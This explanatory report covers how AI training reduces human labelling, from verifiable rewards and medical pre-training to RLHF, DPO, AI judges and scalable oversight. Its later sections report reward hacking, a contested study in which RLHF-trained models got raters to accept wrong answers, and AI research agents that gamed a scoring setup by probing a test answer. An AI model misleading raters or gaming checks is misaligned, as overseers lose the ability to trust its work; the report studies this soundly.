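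DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, applied this method to a language model on a large scale. The model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, wrote 16 answers to each question. In mathematics, an answer earned 1 if its final result matched the reference answer and 0 if it didn't. (There was also a reward for correct formatting.) The training procedure then compared each answer's reward, r_i, with the others:

advantage_i = (r_i − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

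If 4 of the 16 answers are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, so training makes the right ones more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that question. The questions therefore have to be ones the model gets right only some of the time.

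DeepSeek-R1-Zero had no worked solutions to copy during this training. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or 86.7% with a majority vote over several answers. Some sources, such as *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), give an earlier figure of 71.0%.

Reinforcement learning accounts for only part of this improvement. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, found that the base model had "aha moments", in which it stops and reconsiders its reasoning, before any reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-AI explains that the base model was trained on a lot of mathematics and code, so it could already produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. The training depends on this ability because it can reward a right answer only if the model produces one.

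DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For its successor, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek added example conversations that human annotators had helped to write and check, along with rewards based on another AI model's preferences. The score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general requests, rose from 24.7% to 87.6%. The score on the AIME mathematics exam barely changed, at 79.8%, and the score on a Chinese mathematics olympiad fell from 88.1% to 78.8%.

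DeepSeek could train models on automatic checks for much longer than on preference rewards. It trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero on automatic checks for 10,400 steps. In the last stage of training DeepSeek-R1, it used preference rewards only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because using them for longer could lead to reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well without giving better answers.

### How many labels does pre-training save?

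Pre-training helps most when labels are scarce. With 1% of the labelled images, a pre-trained model in *Vascular anatomy-aware self-supervised pre-training for X-ray angiogram analysis* (2026) scored 69.8% at outlining blood vessels, 17 points more than a standard model trained from scratch. *ADFound*, a model for Alzheimer's disease, lost 1.9% of its AUC on one task when its developers cut the labels to a tenth, while three other models lost between 5.0% and 5.8%.

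As with DBT-DINO, how much pre-training reduces the need for labels depends on the task. In *VoxForge*, Anirudh and Thiagarajan (2026) pre-trained a model on 235,000 unlabelled MRI and CT scans, then froze it and trained only a small additional network on scans that experts had outlined. The table gives the results on two tasks as Dice scores, which measure how well the model's outline overlaps with the expert's, from 0% (no overlap) to 100% (a perfect match).

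| Share of labels | Heart MRI: labelled cases | Heart MRI: Dice | Stroke CT: labelled cases | Stroke CT: Dice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8 | 74.7% | 14 | 10.3% |
| 10% | 16 | 83.9% | 27 | 16.8% |
| 25% | 40 | 88.1% | 68 | 31.4% |
| 50% | 80 | 89.5% | 136 | 39.6% |
| 100% | 160 | 90.9% | 272 | 42.7% |

With a tenth of the labels, the model reached 92% of its full-label score on the heart but only 39% on strokes. Using all the labels instead of half added 1.4 points for the heart and 3.1 for strokes, so a hospital that wanted to find strokes would still gain from paying experts to outline more scans.

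Anatomy probably explains the difference. Hearts have roughly the same position and shape in most people, whereas a stroke can damage almost any part of the brain and may be faint on CT. *Streamlining the annotation process by radiologists of volumetric medical images* found a similar pattern with a different kind of model, which did well on organs and bones when given a few annotated scans but poorly on lesions even when given ten.

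Reporting labels as a percentage can make a study seem to have used fewer than it did. Koyun (2026), in *PRISM*, tested eight pre-trained models on small image tiles cut from microscope slides. One percent of the labels meant 2,620 tiles in one dataset and seven in another. With the 2,620 labelled tiles, the models recognised tumours in lymph nodes with AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.98. With 184 labelled tiles, none reached an F1 score of 0.5 on the harder task of telling apart two kinds of bowel polyp.

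Koyun also counted the labels used outside training. The study used a full validation set to adjust the models' confidence, even when it trained on only 1% of the labels. That set accounted for 90% to 96% of all the labels used, so a hospital with only the training labels could not have made the same adjustment.

More detailed labels can also help. Kim, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Ranking-Aware Multiple Instance Learning for Histopathology Slide Classification*, trained models to detect breast cancer that had spread to lymph nodes. Every training slide was labelled as containing cancer or not, and for some slides the model also used a pathologist's outline of the tumour. The AUROC rose from 0.741 without outlines to 0.782 with 9 outlined slides, about 0.81 with 18 and 0.839 with 89, so about two-thirds of the improvement came from the first 18. The model started from a network trained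 on everyday photographs, and outlines might add less to one pre-trained on pathology images.

### What people still provide

Even a model trained without case-by-case labels depends on people for:

- The text it learns from. Radiologists wrote the reports that CheXzero used. DeepSeek-AI pre-trained its base model on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages and e-books, though it found that some of the web pages contained answers from OpenAI's models. A language model can also turn reports into labels, and in *More performant and scalable* (2025) these worked about as well as the official labels, but the information still came from the reports.
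- The selection of data. Two radiologists looked through the scans for TANGERINE and removed corrupted files, scans of other body parts and scans that cut off part of the chest.
- The problems and their checks. DeepSeek-AI used 26,000 mathematics questions from exams and competitions, each with a reference answer. For some programming problems, it had a model write the tests, then kept those that correct submissions passed and faulty ones failed.
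- The test set. The 500 X-rays used to test CheXzero had labels agreed by five radiologists. Removing the training labels does nothing about errors in these.

People wrote the reports and web pages for other purposes, so the developer's labelling budget doesn't include their work. That work would also be hard to replace, because a hospital that could pay for a few hundred more outlined scans could not commission the more than 200,000 reports in MIMIC-CXR.

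### Do models improve faster when answers can be checked?

An automatic check costs little to run, gives the same result every time, and can grade millions of attempts. Training can depend on having a reliable check. DeepSeek-AI, for example, left mathematical proofs out of its training questions because it is hard to determine whether a proof is correct. One solution is to write proofs in a formal language such as Lean, so that a program can check every step. People still have to check that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended.

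Results are weaker where no such check exists. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, asked models to design new tests of AI and had its researchers score them. The researchers considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe "a growing chasm" between verifiable and open-ended tasks. In their first experiments, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents wrote.

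Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, argues that AI can be worse at a task without improving slowly at it. He thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to check. He also argues that checkability is a matter of degree, that the usual training methods still work on hard-to-check tasks but take longer, and that skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to others.

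Todd is right that a failure at one point in time can't establish a trend. The rejected papers and the useless test designs are good evidence of a gap, but researchers would have to repeat the same open-ended tests on newer models to know whether the gap is growing. Kapoor and colleagues plan to do this. DeepSeek-R1's short training on preferences is better evidence that the lack of a reliable check slows training, although it comes from one company and methods have changed since early 2025.

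In medicine, tasks with checkable answers can look similar to tasks without them. An exam question about prostate cancer has an answer key, so a model can practise on thousands like it. DeepSeek-AI included some multiple-choice questions on health and medicine in its training. Whether an 85-year-old man with a slow-growing prostate cancer should have surgery is harder to check, because the outcome may take ten years to appear, nobody will see what would have happened under the other choice, and the right decision depends partly on how he feels about the side effects.

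A hospital could reward a model for something it can measure sooner, such as whether patients return within 30 days. That would be a proxy, like health spending in the program that selected patients for extra care, and training would push the model towards whatever improved the number. Reinforcement learning also needs failures to learn from. Getting 12 of 16 answers to a mathematics question wrong harms no one, but a model can't try 16 treatments on one patient. It could practise on simulated patients, but someone would have to show that they respond to treatment as real patients do.

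## Can AI feedback replace human preference judgements?

Developers train language models on preference data for open-ended tasks, such as writing a letter to a worried patient, that a program can't mark the way it marks a mathematics answer. Preference data consists of judgements about which of two answers is better, and many developers now get these judgements from an AI model instead of a person. In one recent experiment, AI comparisons cost around a hundredth as much as human ones. An AI judge still needs a standard to apply, and the companies that build the largest models spend heavily on experts who can write such standards.

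### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The original method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), starts with demonstrations, which are good answers written by people. If a user asks how to prepare for a mammogram, a demonstration might advise her to wear a top that comes off easily and to avoid deodorant, which can show up on the X-ray. The developer collects many such answers and fine-tunes the model to predict them word by word, with the same loss as in pre-training.

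Paired comparisons come next. The model writes two answers to a question, and a rater picks the better one. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) explain in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* that comparisons usually cost less than demonstrations. They can also lead a model to better answers than any of the demonstrations.

Raters can't judge every answer the model will write during training, so the developer trains a second network, the reward model, to predict their choices. It gives each answer a number, r. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, turns two of these numbers into a probability:

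P(A beats B) = exp(r_A) / [exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)] = σ(r_A − r_B)

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which converts any number into one between 0 and 1. If answer A has a reward of 2 and answer B has 1, the chance that a rater would pick A is 73%. If the rewards are equal, it is 50%. Training adjusts the reward model to lower this loss:

loss = −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected)

The loss is 0.31 if the rater picked A. If the rater picked B, the loss is 1.31, and training lowers A's reward relative to B's.

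Only the gap between the rewards matters, so rewards of 102 and 101 would also give 73%. The formula also assumes that everyone judges quality on the same scale. If 60% of raters choose A, the reward model learns a gap of about 0.4, whether all the raters were unsure or six in ten were certain of A and the rest certain of B. A reward model trained on the psychiatrists who disagreed about disclaimers would learn a single, weaker preference instead of their opposing views.

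Finally, the developer uses reinforcement learning to make the language model produce answers with high rewards. The reward model is only an approximation, so pushing too hard can lead to reward hacking. To limit this, the training objective includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it stood after the demonstrations:

objective = average reward − β × KL(model, reference model)

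KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities have moved, and β sets the strength of the penalty. An exact formula gives the probabilities that maximise the objective:

new probability of y = reference probability of y × exp(r_y / β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose there are two possible answers, with reference probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and rewards of 1 and 2. With β = 1, the probability of the second answer rises from 0.20 to 0.40. With β = 0.1, it rises above 0.999. This increase is helpful if the reward model is right about this question, but harmful if it is wrong.

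### Direct preference optimisation

A language model has far too many possible answers for anyone to calculate Z, so RLHF approximates the solution by generating answers and scoring them. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) takes a shortcut. Rearranging the last formula gives the reward in terms of the probabilities:

r_y = β log(new probability of y / reference probability of y) + β log Z

Both answers to a question have the same Z, so it cancels out of the difference between their rewards. Putting that difference into the Bradley-Terry loss gives:

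loss = −log σ(β [log ratio_preferred − log ratio_rejected])

Each ratio is the answer's probability under the model in training divided by its probability under the reference model. The developer can train on this loss directly, without a separate reward model or generating new answers. At the start both ratios are 1, so the loss is 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.626 with β = 0.1.

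Preference data can go out of date. Lambert explains that it works best when the answers being compared come from the model being trained or a closely related one, so a company that buys human comparisons for one model may need to buy more for the next.

### Replacing the raters

In both methods, the loss requires only a winner and a loser from each comparison, so a developer can have a language model pick the winner instead of a person and leave the rest of the training unchanged.

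*Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes several ways to use AI feedback in place of human preference judgements. The simplest is to show an existing model two answers and ask which is better. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write a list of principles, and a model uses them to criticise and revise answers and to produce preference labels. In self-rewarding training, the model being trained also judges the answers.

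A rubric is more specific than a list of principles, because it lists what a good answer to a particular question should contain. For the mammogram question, a rubric might award a point for mentioning deodorant and deduct one for telling the woman to stop taking her medication. An AI judge can then check each item separately, which is less reliable than running a program's tests but easier than deciding whether an answer is "good".

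AI judges have biases of their own. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* reports that they favour longer answers. The order of the answers can also affect the choice, so careful developers randomise it.

People aren't a perfect standard either, and a confident tone can sway them. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), researchers swapped human annotators' preferences and the annotators didn't notice, a failure known as choice blindness. AI judges relied on superficial cues. Reward models also learned from the unstable labels without any visible change in the usual test results, so a developer might never notice the problem.

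Researchers often validate an AI judge by checking whether it agrees with people as often as people agree with each other. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026), three annotators compared answers to 60 questions from an engineering forum. The AI judge, GPT-5-nano, agreed with them 62% to 78% of the time, and they agreed with each other 69.3% of the time on average.

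A judge that passes this test can still be a poor substitute for a majority vote among several people. If an AI judge favors long answers, it will favor them across all 100,000 comparisons, and asking it again won't correct the bias.

### Spending the same money on people and on AI

Human and AI labels differ so much in price that comparing equal numbers of them isn't much use to a developer with a fixed budget. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) instead compared the labels that equal amounts of money would buy. They trained three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B) on two tasks, answering helpfully and summarising Reddit posts. They trained each model first on the preferred answers, as demonstrations, and then on the preference pairs with DPO.

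The human comparisons came from existing datasets. For the synthetic data, a fine-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B wrote all the text, including the user's questions, which it wrote as a randomly chosen persona. It produced two candidate answers for each conversation or post. A larger model, Qwen-3-32B, then compared the two answers 32 times in random order, and the majority verdict decided the winner.

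Banerjee and colleagues priced a human comparison at $1.30, while an AI-generated one cost $0.0102 for helpfulness and $0.0194 for summarisation. Nearly all of the AI cost was for judging. Writing the conversations cost less than $16 of the $1,068 spent on the helpfulness data. Using one vote per pair instead of 32 would have cut the price to about $0.0005 but made the labels less stable.

| Budget | Human comparisons | Synthetic, helpfulness | Synthetic, summarisation |
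|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 76 | about 9,800 | about 5,200 |
| $400 | 307 | about 39,200 | about 20,600 |
| $1,000 | 769 | about 98,000 | about 51,500 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | not tested | not tested |

An AI judge, gpt-oss-20b, compared each trained model's answers to 2,048 test prompts with reference answers. The win rate is the share of comparisons the trained model won.

Synthetic data gave most of its benefit within the first few hundred dollars of spending, and within the first $100 for summarisation. Win rates then levelled off or fell. Olmo's win rate on helpfulness dropped from 87.6% to 79.4% when the budget rose to $1,000, while the share of its answers that stopped mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that extra examples from the same small generator and the same judge add less and less new information.

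Human data was slower to help but kept improving the models. On helpfulness, models trained on up to 769 comparisons from HelpSteer3, a dataset whose annotators followed explicit guidelines, stayed close to the untrained baseline. With $13,000 of human data, Llama and Qwen beat their best results from synthetic data, but Olmo didn't. On summarisation, human data didn't catch up with synthetic data for any of the three models. Llama reached 59% with human data and 72% with synthetic data. Qwen fell from 41% without training to 20% after 230 human comparisons, and took about 6,000 to recover.

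The source of the human data also mattered. In the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, the "preferred" answer is a Reddit comment that scored higher than another comment on the same post, even though it was posted later. Models trained on this dataset performed worse than the untrained baseline in all three model families. Reddit scores are a proxy label, since a comment can earn votes by being funny or easy to see.

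Banerjee and colleagues also tried splitting $13,000 between human and synthetic comparisons. For helpfulness, 5% of the money buys about 64,000 synthetic comparisons, while the other 95% buys 9,500 human ones, so they tested spending 95% to 99% of the budget on human comparisons. No split had a higher average win rate than the better source alone, and Llama's mixtures scored only 52% to 56% on summarisation.

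Some ways of combining human and AI labels work better than simply mixing them. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) uses a smaller set of human labels to correct the AI judge's bias, and this worked better than mixing.

### Can the result be trusted?

An AI judge may have favoured the models trained on another AI judge's choices. Banerjee and colleagues checked for this by having two of the authors label 50 test comparisons per task. They also compared the judge with a second, larger AI model on a much bigger sample.

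| Agreement between | Helpfulness | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|
| The two authors | 80% | 60% |
| AI judge and first author | 72% | 78% |
| AI judge and second author | 76% | 66% |
| AI judge and second AI judge | 84% | 66% |

The judge agreed with the authors about as often as the authors agreed with each other. For summarisation, that is an easy standard to meet, because the authors' Cohen's kappa was only 0.21. Each figure based on 50 comparisons also has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

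The judge disagreed with one author on 22% of the summaries and with the other on 34%. Random disagreements would only have made the 13-point gap between Llama's two results harder to detect, but disagreements that favoured the style of the synthetic data could account for all of it.

Length is one possible source of such a bias. It can't easily explain the helpfulness results, because AI judges tend to favour long answers, and models trained on synthetic data gave much shorter ones than those trained on HelpSteer3 (an average of 82 tokens against 288). Length could have affected the summarisation results, because the judge was instructed to consider accuracy only after both summaries had passed a test of format and conciseness. Models trained on human data wrote summaries averaging 213 tokens, compared with 92 for synthetic data. But length can't be the only factor, because the mixed models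 wrote the shortest summaries and still scored poorly.

More human checking would have been affordable. Human judgements cost $1.30 each, so collecting 300 for each of Llama's two summarisation models would have cost $780. That would have been enough to estimate the gap between the models to within about 8 points.

The experiment also does not isolate the effect of using an AI judge, because the synthetic data had different questions and answers from the human data. The models learned to imitate the preferred answers before they learned from the comparisons, so some of the benefit may have come from copying a competent assistant. A direct test would need people and an AI to label the same pairs.

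The price of $1.30 is also uncertain. Banerjee and colleagues derived it from an earlier project in which crowdworkers tried to provoke a chatbot into harmful answers, which is a different task from comparing two replies. Their conclusions hold for any price from $1.00 to $1.60, but real prices vary much more. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), people took an average of 419 seconds to compare two long answers. At $45 an hour, each comparison would cost $5.24, so $13,000 would buy about 2,500 comparisons instead of 10,000.

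Raters can provide more than a choice between two answers. CH-Wang and colleagues also asked annotators to mark passages they liked or disliked and give reasons, which took only 9% longer. A model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, and each rewrite gave a new training pair in which the revised version was preferred. In human evaluations, a model trained on these pairs had an Elo rating (a score based on head-to-head results, as in chess) 169 points higher than one trained on ordinary comparisons. That corresponds to winning about 73% of the time, although the true difference could be as small as 4 points. Having people find the faults and AI fix them may work better than leaving both tasks to either one.

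Banerjee and colleagues caution that a stronger generator or larger models could change their results. They also tested no human helpfulness data between $1,000 and $13,000, so human data may have caught up with AI feedback well below $13,000. The experiment gives a small team with a few hundred dollars a good reason to use AI feedback, but a company with a thousand times that budget can't learn much from it about where to stop.

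### What the raters are for

Whether an AI can replace raters also depends on why a developer consulted them. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters, called extension, evidence and authority.

Annotators apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. OpenAI's researchers described their work on InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, as aligning it to their own preferences. They tended to reject applicants for the annotation work who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. If designers think an annotator got a case wrong, they have no reason to keep the label.

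This is the easiest role for a model to fill. The designers can write down what they want, compare the model's labels with their own on a sample, and rewrite the instructions if the labels are wrong. *Human or Synthetic?* provides a small test of extension, because the people who checked its judge had also designed it. Only two of the four results reached 75%, though the tasks were different from OpenAI's. A company that preferred Expert C's strict approach to disclaimers could have an AI apply it to a million responses, and the psychiatrists' disagreement would no longer affect the labels.

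Annotators provide evidence when they know something the designers don't. This may be a fact, such as the correct dose of a drug, or a community's opinion, such as whether people would find a joke offensive. In the second case, Coyne warns against removing annotators who disagree, because the designers are trying to measure the spread of opinion.

A model used as a judge can provide evidence about facts if someone has tested it against a reliable reference standard. But the judge and the model in training may share mistakes because they learned from similar text. If both learned the same wrong dose for a drug, the judge may prefer the wrong answer in every comparison. Human evidence about a community's opinions is harder to replace. A model can estimate those opinions from its training text, but asking one model 32 times isn't the same as polling 32 people, and only a survey of real people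 can show whether the estimate is right.

Authority, by contrast, depends on who the annotators are. Suppose a chatbot's designers must decide whether the chatbot should take a position on a politically disputed question. Coyne thinks they should seek binding input from the public, and compares a representative group of annotators to a "mini-legislature". The designers would have reason to follow the group's decision even if they thought it was mistaken.

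A model can't represent the public in choosing the principles for judging answers, because it is not a member of the public and nobody chose it as a representative. But it can apply decisions that a legitimate group has made. In Collective Constitutional AI, for example, a representative outside group chooses the principles and a model uses them to judge answers.

One objection is that ordinary raters never had the authority to speak for the public, so the public loses nothing when an AI replaces them. Companies don't usually hire raters as a random sample of the public, and some remove those who disagree with the designers. The objection is true of much current practice, but it also means that a company can't use its raters to justify a contested decision. Coyne warns that companies may appear to pass responsibility to annotators while keeping control themselves.

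Coyne recommends judging each quality by a separate procedure. A company could have an AI judge tone against its style guide, ask pharmacists about doses, and put political questions to a sample of the public. This would cost more, and somebody would still have to decide how to weigh the qualities when they conflict.

### What AI companies still buy from people

Outsiders don't know how much of the preference data behind the latest models comes from people. Lambert says many new teams skip human data because it is so hard to collect. A small contract might cost about $500,000 and deliver weekly batches for six weeks, with much of the early work thrown away.

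The market for expert labour is more visible, and it is growing. Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026) describes Mercor, a San Francisco company that places tens of thousands of experts, including doctors, lawyers and social workers, in part-time contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) reports, in Chinese, figures that The Information obtained from a Mercor financial document. Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, up 70% on a year earlier, and about 91% came from companies that build foundation models. Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, or roughly $400 million in those six months. Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a security incident in March and had not resumed it by July.

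Much of the work is writing standards. Josh Dzieza spoke to dozens of workers for a feature in The Verge, according to Longreads. A Chinese version, 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), follows a writer under the pseudonym Katya. She joined a project in which several hundred people wrote questions that users might ask, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of what made it ideal. Each task took hours. AI companies have spent billions of dollars on such criteria because a financial analysis or an advertisement can't be tested the way code can. Workers also still do ordinary rating. Katya's next job was to grade users' conversations with a chatbot for tone and for how well it followed instructions.

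Recruiters advertise up to $400 an hour for attorneys, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Advertised rates are a poor guide to what most people earn. Katya first came to Mercor through an advertisement offering $45 an hour or more, but her first project stopped two days after she started and never resumed.

Spending on experts can rise even as AI takes over the comparisons. In an afternoon, an expert might compare 30 pairs of long answers, or write a rubric that an AI judge could use to grade thousands of attempts at the same task. But the spending isn't proof that the expert data improves the models. Lambert thinks companies have probably wasted millions of dollars on preference data that never contributed to a final model.

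Companies are also paying for training environments, in which a model attempts tasks in simulated software and an automatic check often determines its reward. In a newsletter from the research institute Epoch AI, Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on these environments in a year. They could replace human grading for some tasks. In July 2026, Mercor announced that it was buying a company that designs such environments.

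## Can people supervise AI work that they cannot easily check?

Experts who write rubrics or compare answers have to know what a good answer looks like. This gets harder as models produce longer and more specialised work, such as a large program or an answer based on a report that the rater has no time to read. Preference training rewards whatever raters approve, so it can reward mistakes they don't notice.

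Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 60 are right. If raters approve 90% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, they approve 54 right answers and 16 wrong ones, or 70 in total. If training then makes the wrong answers more persuasive, so that raters approve 65% of them, they approve 26 wrong answers and the total rises to 80. The developer sees approval rise by ten points, although the model still gets only 60 answers right.

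### Does training teach models to mislead raters?

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people judge AI work that they cannot easily check, using two tasks with known answers. In one, a small language model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a program. The researchers hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program in Python to judge work the models produced before and after reinforcement learning. The readers had three minutes per answer and the students ten minutes per program.

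| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar answers | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot comparisons | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Accuracy barely improved in any of the three experiments. The programming reward was based on only two simple tests because students wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests when checking a program. After training, some wrong programs passed every test a student wrote. One of these passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The original model's attempt at the same problem passed 58.3% but usually failed the student's first test.

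These results are now in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and argue that major bugs, which made the training unrealistic and very prone to reward hacking, may have caused much of the effect. They fixed the bugs in one experiment and found no evidence for the original claims. They don't dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead people.

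The 2024 figures are therefore a poor guide to how much ordinary preference training misleads raters, although one corrected experiment isn't enough to establish this either. The figures in the "before" column are more reliable, since bugs in the later training can't easily explain them. Even before that training, people working under a time limit accepted between 30% and 47% of the wrong outputs.

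### Training a strong model on weak labels

Another approach is to accept that supervisors will make mistakes and look for training methods that work anyway. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this at OpenAI by using a small model in place of the human supervisor. The small model labels a set of examples, making many mistakes, and a much larger model trains on those labels. The researchers also train a copy of the large model on correct labels to see how well it could have done. They then calculate the share of the performance gap that the weak labels recovered:

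performance gap recovered = (result − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

If the weak supervisor is right 60% of the time, and the large model reaches 75% after training on the supervisor's labels and 90% after training on correct labels, the share of the gap closed is (75 − 60) / (90 − 60) = one half. If the large model copied every mistake, it would also score 60%, and the share would be zero.

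A student model can outperform its supervisor because it has already learned much of what it needs in pre-training. The labels mainly have to indicate which task to do, and they can do that even if many are wrong. This works less well if the supervisor's mistakes follow a simple pattern, because the student can learn that pattern too.

In the first results, from 2023, GPT-4 learned from a model at the level of GPT-2, which is several years older, and typically recovered about half of the gap on 22 language tasks. The strongest student recovered only about 25% with the weakest supervisor. This rose to nearly 80% when the researchers changed the loss to reward the student for confidence in its own answers, even when those answers contradicted the labels. But when the student was a reward model, it usually recovered only about 10%.

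Burns and colleagues give two reasons why supervising a superhuman model could be harder than their experiments suggest. Their large models had learned from text written by people who could do the tested tasks well, and such text may not exist for superhuman work. A future model may also be very good at predicting what a human would say, so it could more easily copy a human supervisor's mistakes.

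Newer methods come much closer to the ceiling. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to predict whether each of the weak model's labels was correct, based on that model's internal activity. They then trained the strong model only on the labels that the network rated most likely to be correct. The table shows the results for one pair of models on multiple-choice questions, on which the weak model scored 43.1%. The third column applies the formula above. The fourth uses the paper's own measure, whose baseline is the strong model's score before training instead of the weak model's score.

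| Strong model's training labels | Accuracy | Gap recovered, from weak model | Gap recovered, from untrained strong model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8% | 81% | 0% |
| Weak labels chosen at random | 74.7% | 83% | 12% |
| Most trusted weak labels | 80.9% | 99% | 96% |
| Correct labels | 81.2% | 100% | 100% |

Filtering clearly helped here. Training on random weak labels added less than one point to what the strong model could already do, even though the 83% in the second row would sound impressive on its own. Percentages from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same starting point.

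The filter also needed correct labels, which came from a different set of multiple-choice questions with an answer key. It worked well on new questions of the same kind, but less well when applied to a different kind of task, such as going from multiple-choice questions to chess. A developer could therefore use it where people can reliably label some similar cases, but perhaps not where nobody can check anything similar.

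In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic had AI agents look for better training methods. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods to predict chat preferences and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97% within five days, for about $18,000. These experiments used small models. When the team tried one of the agents' best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise.

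The agents' work also needed checking. They could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the score each time, so some changed the answer to a single test question to see which answer scored higher. On a programming task, agents ran the programs to get the labels instead of using the weak model. The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks, and they recommend testing the agents' methods on new datasets.

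### AI-written critiques

A different approach is to make the work easier to check. An AI-written critique points to a possible fault, so a rater can check one claim instead of the whole answer. For example, if the critique is that a program gives the wrong result for the list [7, 1, 4], the rater can run the program on that list. The rater doesn't have to trust the critic as long as the claim is easy to test.

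The weaker party can also provide critiques. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) argues that a weak supervisor can point out problems more easily than it can produce the right label or judge a complete answer. For example, a patient who can't grade a treatment plan might still notice that it ignores an allergy.

Giving raters critiques of the work they are checking has had mixed results. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work in which CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that criticises programs, did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than it did alone. A persuasive critique can also discourage people from thinking for themselves. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that raters who are "spoon-fed" an answer might always defer to the AI.

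### Combining human and AI ratings

Jain and colleagues measured the value of human ratings and the effect of different kinds of help. They used 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini, each of which careful raters had already marked as accurate or inaccurate. An AI fact-checker with a search engine was right about 87.7% of them. Ordinary raters were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote.

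The AI was still less accurate than people on some sentences. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as its confidence. On the 280 sentences where confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%. Using the human verdict for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, with people rating only 15% of the sentences. The result is probably slightly optimistic, because the researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences.

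They then gave raters different parts of the AI's output for the low-confidence sentences. Showing raters search results with quoted evidence worked best. It raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's own verdict was right, and did not lower it when the verdict was wrong (64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help). Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to about 85% when the AI was right, but made raters significantly less accurate when it was wrong.

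The combined system reached 91.3% with majority votes from raters who saw the evidence. Some of that improvement may have come from practice, because many raters had already done the task. In a later round, individual raters reached 82.7% without assistance, and the combined system reached 90.3% without assisting them. Showing raters the evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

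Combining ratings has worked less well on other tasks. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried it on questions about science, long documents and deception. The combination scored 69.3%, against 68.9% for the AI alone. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. The AI was also about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so its confidence was little use for deciding which questions to give to people.

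### Splitting a task into parts

Xu and colleagues also had a model break hard questions into subtasks, answer them and rate its confidence in each answer. People answered the subtasks where its confidence was below 80%, and the model combined the answers into a final one. For example, a person checking a claim that a film's director was older than its star might only need to look up one date of birth.

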